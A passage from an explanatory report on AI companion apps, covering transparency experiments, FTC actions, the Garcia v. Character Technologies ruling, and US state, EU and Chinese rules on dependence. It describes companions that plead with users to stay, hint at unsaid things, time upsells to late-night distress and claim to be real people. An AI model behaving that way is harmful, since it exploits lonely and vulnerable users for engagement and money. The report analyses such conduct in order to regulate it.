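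For *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited passers-by at places such as fairs and a museum to talk to a Replika character called Jackie for 15 minutes. Beforehand, participants read either that Jackie had a deep mind and emotions or that it simulated social behaviour without any. Those who read that it had a mind were somewhat less sceptical that they could feel in step with Jackie, but no more inclined to think that its company could be fulfilling. Every participant read one of the two descriptions, so the experiment cannot show whether claiming a mind reduced scepticism or denying one increased it. It also provides little evidence about how repeated reminders that a companion has no mind affect somebody who has been in love with it for a year.

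An experiment on political persuasion suggests that telling users a chatbot's purpose is more useful than telling them it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports on about 1,500 people who discussed policies with a chatbot. Some saw a label identifying it as AI, some saw a notice that it was intended to persuade them, and the rest saw neither. Of those who saw neither, 98% still knew they had been talking to an AI, so almost nobody needed the label. The chatbot was less persuasive when people saw the notice about its purpose. A companion app could similarly tell users when a message is meant to sell them something, although people may forgive a companion they love more readily than a political chatbot.

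The statement "I am an AI" also leaves out most of what disillusioned users wish they had known, such as how much the companion will remember and that it tends to agree with whatever they say. Zhang and Xie recommend showing users what the system has stored about them and when a reply draws on it. An app could explain such things before the first conversation, when users have no bond to lose, and would then have less need to interrupt them when they are in distress.

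Some users want help limiting their use. The Replika user who later made friends at college told the researchers she would have liked some. She used to shut her phone in a drawer so she could study, because her companion "always had something good to say".

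## How courts and regulators try to identify exploitation

Most laws that apply to AI companions do not mention exploitation. They require proof of something easier to define, such as a false claim, an injury or a missing notice. They are hardest to apply when the user is an adult who knows the companion is software, like the invented subscriber who bought Robin's voice at 11.40 at night.

### False promises and unfair practices

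In January 2025, three campaign groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate Replika. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), the groups alleged that Replika's maker, Luka, used deceptive marketing and design and targeted its advertising at vulnerable people. Adam Billen of Encode said that Replika promised to cure users' loneliness and treat their mental illness, but was "engineered to exploit users for their time, money, and personal data". These are only allegations. Anyone can send the FTC a complaint, and the agency does not have to act on it.

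The groups relied on a law that bans "unfair or deceptive" practices, and it has a separate test for each. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. If a company aims its advertising at lonely people, the FTC considers how a reasonable person in that group would understand it. A user who knows that Replika is software could still be misled about what it will do for them. No trial has yet shown that a companion relieves loneliness for long, so a company that promised lasting relief would find that claim hard to defend.

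The FTC can find a practice unfair even if it involves no false claim, but it must show that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. Robin's midnight offer might meet this test. An extra $10 a month is a small loss, but the FTC can add up small losses across many people. The company would reply that the subscriber could have put down the phone, but this would look weak if many midnight buyers changed their minds by morning. The comfort of hearing Robin's voice would not justify the timing, since an offer at noon would provide the same comfort.

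Since 1980, the FTC's policy has been that emotional harm alone does not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so it can act more easily over an unwanted subscription than over grief or dependence. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The FTC could bring these claims even though the customers knew what Prime was. The same approach could work against companion apps, since four of the five that researchers inspected in November 2025 did not clearly explain how to cancel.

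EPIC's *Federal Trade Commission Refers Complaint to the Justice Department* (2025) reports that in January 2025 the FTC referred a complaint about My AI, the chatbot inside Snap's social media app, to the Justice Department. The agency said it had "reason to believe" that Snap was breaking the law or about to, but gave no details. That is the threshold for bringing a case and does not prove that Snap did anything wrong.

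### What the FTC asked companies

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they run and earn money from companion products. The companies included Meta, OpenAI and the company behind Character.AI, but not Luka. The *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) defines these products broadly enough to include general-purpose assistants and requires sworn answers covering the period since January 2022.

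Many of the questions concern the links between money, engagement and harm. Companies had to report each product's monthly revenue and profit, and any association they had found between earnings and engagement. They also had to give the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of the minutes people spent on each product per day. Those figures would show how widely use varies around Character.AI's reported average of two hours. The order lists "extended or excessive use" as a possible negative impact, and companies had to provide research on such impacts, including A/B tests.

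The table compares the questions with the five signs of exploitation suggested earlier.

| Sign | What the FTC requested | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The company gains from dependence | Revenue and profit by source and age group | Profit from users who have tried and failed to cut down |
| The design increases dependence | Features that lengthen chats, and research on their effects | Experiments the company never ran |
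| The app overrides users' stated aims | Complaints, and time limits the company considered | Aims that the app never recorded |
| Vulnerable users pay more | Prices, and the audiences for advertisements | Offers made to particular users during a chat |
| The company makes leaving costly | Tools for deleting data | The number of steps needed to cancel |

The order also covers safeguards that a company considered and rejected, why it rejected them, and concerns that employees raised. Companies seldom publish this kind of evidence of intent.

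But the order is part of a study, not a case against any company. The FTC will report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymously, so the public may learn that some companies found a link between distress and revenue, but not which ones. Such studies can also be slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. Its announcement of the study of AI companions emphasised children and teenagers, although the questions cover users of every age.

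### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over evidence about one user. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app within a couple of months, and that its design had caused his death.

The main ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida on 21 May 2025. The defendants had asked the court to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the court therefore could not consider what Google might have done to address concerns its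 employees had raised in 2021.

Product liability makes a manufacturer responsible for injuries caused by a defective product. Character.AI's owner argued that the app was a service, and courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products. The court allowed Garcia to bring product liability claims over defects in the app, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, characters programmed with human mannerisms, and the absence of any way to exclude indecent content.

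The line between design and content is hard to draw for an AI companion. A missing age check is clearly design, and a character's opinion of a film is clearly content. A plea such as "I need you" is content when a user reads it, but it may also result from training that rewarded longer conversations, so a plaintiff would do better to challenge the training than the plea itself.

Garcia also had to show that the company owed her son a duty of care. The court rejected her argument that control over the app created a special relationship like that between a hospital and a patient. But it accepted that a company that creates and can control a foreseeable risk must reduce it or take precautions. That reasoning does not depend on the user's age or on whether the user misunderstands what the companion is.

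The claim under Florida's consumer protection law was narrower. Garcia had to allege a deceptive practice, a resulting harm and actual damages. She alleged that characters insisted they were real people and that her son believed the one he talked to most. An adult who never believed a character was a real person would need to identify a different deception.

The only claim the court dismissed outright was intentional infliction of emotional distress, the one that sounds most like emotional manipulation. Florida law usually requires such a claim to involve both offensive physical contact and conduct aimed at the person suing.

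### Unjust enrichment

Unjust enrichment was the claim closest to the philosophers' idea of exploitation, because it concerns the company's gain as well as the user's loss. A plaintiff must show that the company knowingly accepted and kept a benefit, and that keeping it would be unfair. Garcia alleged that her son paid $9.99 a month and supplied personal data that the company used to hold his attention and collect more data. The defendants replied that he received the premium features in return. At that stage, the court was not prepared to say that access to the app was adequate compensation for his data.

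An adult would find this route much harder. In Florida, a plaintiff cannot claim unjust enrichment if a contract covers the same subject. Garcia could void any contract her son had made because he was a minor, but the subscriber who bought Robin's voice generally could not void theirs. The law would hold the subscriber to terms they accepted before they became attached, which Goodin warns against in his account of dependence.

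### The settlement and the problem of cause

Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits in January 2026, including the Florida case, according to AlgeriaTech, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. The Florida case produced useful legal tests but no findings about what the company had done. Seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025, several on behalf of adult users, allege that GPT-4o's design fostered dependence.

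Proving that a design harmed a particular person is difficult. According to Garcia's own complaint, her son's therapist, who did not know about the app, thought that social media was causing his problems. Even an excellent randomised trial might not settle an individual case. Suppose a feature raises the risk of a serious breakdown from 1% to 1.5% a year. Among 10,000 users, 150 would have a breakdown, 50 of them because of the feature. If r₀ is the risk without the feature and r₁ the risk with it, the chance that it caused any one of these breakdowns is

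(r₁ − r₀)/r₁ ≈ 33%

Civil courts usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. On statistics alone, none of the 150 could prove this unless the feature had at least doubled the risk. Chat records might help some of them, for example by showing that the companion had urged someone to stop seeing a doctor. But a regulator could act on the 50 extra breakdowns without having to show which of the 150 they were.

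### Notices and reminders

*New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) created the first of the state companion laws discussed here, and it took effect on 5 November 2025. Companies must have a procedure for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also tell users, at the start of a conversation and every three hours, that they are not communicating with a human. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, or about $5.5 million over a year, which is slightly more than Character.AI's revenue in August 2026.

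California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to have a suicide-prevention procedure. A company must tell adults that a companion is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

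Neither law bans designs that foster dependence, so a company could comply with both and still make Robin's offer every night. An early version of California's bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage excessive use, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB243* (2025), but the final law does not. From July 2027, companies must report to the state how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports may help in assessing suicide risk, but not in identifying who spends most or cannot stop.

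The definitions also differ in ways that affect people who use assistants as companions. New York excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers ChatGPT, even when a user treats it as a boyfriend. California covers any system capable of meeting social needs, and its main business exclusion applies only to bots used solely for business purposes. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that this approach may cover tutors and assistants.

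### Bans on manipulative designs for minors

By spring 2026, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington had enacted AI companion laws, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). The Washington and Oregon laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns businesses that complying with California's law will not be enough, because the two newer laws also restrict manipulative ways of keeping users engaged.

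The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), in the version that the state's House passed, requires companies to try to prevent companions from manipulating minors, for example by simulating distress or abandonment when a user wants to leave, encouraging isolation from family and friends, or presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going. A parent or official could check for the first by saying goodbye to the companion, as De Freitas and colleagues did.

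That experiment also suggests a gap in the list, which clearly covers pleas to stay but may not cover hints that something has been left unsaid, because they express no distress. The hints were also more effective than the pleas. A court might decide that they fall under another item on the list, statements "designed to discourage taking breaks", but the company could say that nobody designed them. A company might therefore drop the pleas and keep the hints.

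Oregon requires companies to stop chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Oregon and Washington differ over how much a company must know about a user's age. Washington's rules for minors apply if the company knows that the user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors. Oregon's apply if the company has reason to believe that the user is a minor, which could include the user mentioning homework. California requires its reminders for minors only if the company actually knows that the user is a minor, which gives companies some incentive not to find out users' ages.

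New York lawmakers approved a much stricter bill in June 2026 and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). The Senate's text, *S. 9051--B* (2026), would ban flattery, emotional appeals and claims of a personal relationship in chatbots for minors. A chatbot could not use personal information that a minor had given it more than 12 hours earlier. This limit would prevent a long-term bond more directly than any reminder, but it would also stop a chatbot from remembering details such as a child's fear of dogs.

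Under the bill, the attorney general could ask a court to make a company give up its profits from a violation. That remedy suits exploitation because it removes the unfair gain even when the user's loss is hard to measure. But companies could still offer the banned features to anyone they had confirmed was an adult.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to banning exploitation by name. Since 2 February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Because the effect is enough, a regulator does not have to prove that the company intended to distort anyone's behaviour.

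Loneliness does not fit easily into that definition. The Act's preamble gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples of a relevant situation. A recent divorce might count as a social situation, but a long-standing attachment to a companion probably would not. The harm must also be significant. A $10 upgrade that keeps someone up for an hour would probably not qualify, although the same offer repeated every week for two years might.

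A second ban covers techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive, or that work beneath a person's awareness. It protects everyone, vulnerable or not. The ban applies only if the technique noticeably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. This test resembles Manzini and colleagues' account of exploitation. Neither ban would cover the seller of water in the desert, because the buyer is better off for the deal.

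### China's rules on emotional interaction

China directly regulates the relationship between users and AI companions. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft would have required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene if they found addiction. It also proposed a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use and a ban on making dependence a design goal.

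The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the draft as a significant expansion of Chinese AI policy, which initially focused on controlling content. It also questioned whether the rules would cover only companions or almost every chatbot. The final version, which five agencies issued on 10 April 2026, is more specific. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), the rules apply to services that offer "continuous" emotional interaction, a word that was not in the draft's definition. They took effect on 15 July, the date of the Doubao closure.

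Article 10 of the final rules sets requirements for how providers design their services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (2026). In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, a Chinese law article on more precise regulation, Dong and Wang (2026) still find the definitions imprecise and object that the rules identify vulnerable groups by a single criterion. They propose also considering users' mental state. This would protect a depressed 40-year-old whom an age limit misses, but providers would first have to identify which users are depressed.

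Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares China's draft with the laws of New York and California. Xin argues that the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool, let users decide how close to get to it, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China accepts that users are vulnerable and tries to build social values into the design. Washington's and Oregon's laws weaken this contrast for minors, but it still holds for how most American companion laws treat adults.

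### Which tests could protect an informed adult?

The table applies the main tests to an adult who knows that the companion is software.

| Legal route | What someone must show | Could it help this adult? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC: deception | A misleading claim that affects consumers' choices | Yes, if the claim concerns price, benefits or features |
| FTC: unfairness | Substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and benefits do not outweigh | Yes, most easily for unwanted payments |
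| Product liability | A defect in the app caused an injury | Yes, but cause is hard to prove |
| Unjust enrichment in Florida | The company kept a benefit unfairly | Rarely, because a contract usually applies |
| New York and California laws now in force | A missing notice or suicide-prevention procedure | Not against exploitation |
| Washington and Oregon engagement bans | A banned technique used on a minor | No |
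| EU ban on exploiting vulnerability | A recognised vulnerability, distorted behaviour and significant harm | Possibly |
| China's 2026 rules | A provider failed to meet its duties | Possibly, through rules on design |

Disclosure rules are least useful to an adult who already knows the information that must be disclosed. Outcome rules, such as product liability, apply to adults, but usually only after someone has suffered serious harm. Design rules can work before such harm occurs and do not require proof of what a user believed, but the clearest American ones protect only minors.

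The FTC's unfairness test fits best among the American legal routes because the agency can use it to compare an offer made at midnight with one made at noon, without condemning AI companionship as a whole. This still depends on the agency choosing to bring a case and obtaining records of the company's experiments.

### Speech, privacy and exemptions

Critics object that many of these rules restrict speech. The free-speech organisation FIRE argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that assembling words into intelligible messages is the essence of speech, even when AI helps to produce them. It asked for an immediate appeal in the Garcia case, as did the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). The court had accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared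 at that stage to hold that the characters' output was speech. The parties settled without resolving that question.

The free-speech objection to regulating AI companions is strong against a ban on flattery or personal opinions. Officials would have to decide whether "That's a brave plan" was flattery or honest encouragement, and companies might make their chatbots say less than the law permits. The objection is weaker against rules on when an app can offer an upgrade or how many steps it takes to cancel. Lawmakers who want to prevent exploitation could therefore begin with sales and cancellations, where rules would restrict very little speech.

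Rules that depend on age or vulnerability raise privacy problems. New York's bill would require companies to check that each user is an adult before offering the restricted features. To limit the harm to privacy, companies would have to delete the information immediately and offer at least one method that does not need government identification or that preserves anonymity. A duty to detect dependence is more intrusive, because the provider must analyse intimate conversations. Most of the people it flags may not be dependent, as the arithmetic of rare conditions showed. Records collected to protect users can also be put to other uses later, as Character.AI's users learned when its risk scores became part of a proposed sale.

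Restrictions may also fail to change what people do, as the doubts about reminders suggest. A teenager who loses a romantic character on a large app could turn to a hobbyist's model with no suicide-prevention procedure. This risk is a good reason to measure what happens after a ban, but a weak reason to let a large company plead with children to stay.

Exemptions can undo a law with less public notice. New York's current exclusion depends partly on how a company markets its product, so changing the marketing might help the company avoid the rules. The stricter bill would exempt a productivity tool only if it could not respond on other topics. The wording of such exemptions is worth a great deal to a company with a general-purpose assistant, so legislators have good reason to publish who proposed it.

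### The case for a duty of care

Supporters of broader regulation want companies to take responsibility for dependence among adults too. An article in Just Security argues that the United States should move beyond state laws centred on children and suicide, and treat emotional dependency as a material risk "across all generations", ideally through federal law.

A duty of care would require a company to take reasonable steps against harm it could foresee. A company could not escape this duty, as it could Washington's list, by replacing a banned plea with a more effective hint. The duty would also cover a general-purpose assistant that people had started using as a companion. But "reasonable" is vague, and a nervous company might respond by cutting off anyone who seemed attached, causing the kind of loss that Replika's users suffered in 2023.

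A legal duty that covers only harms a company knew about would reward companies that chose not to look for them. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by tying the duty to experiments companies already run. A company that tests whether a feature increases use would also have to test whether the feature makes it harder for users to cut down, and remove or redesign it if so. The company would also have to warn users before withdrawing a companion, except in an emergency.
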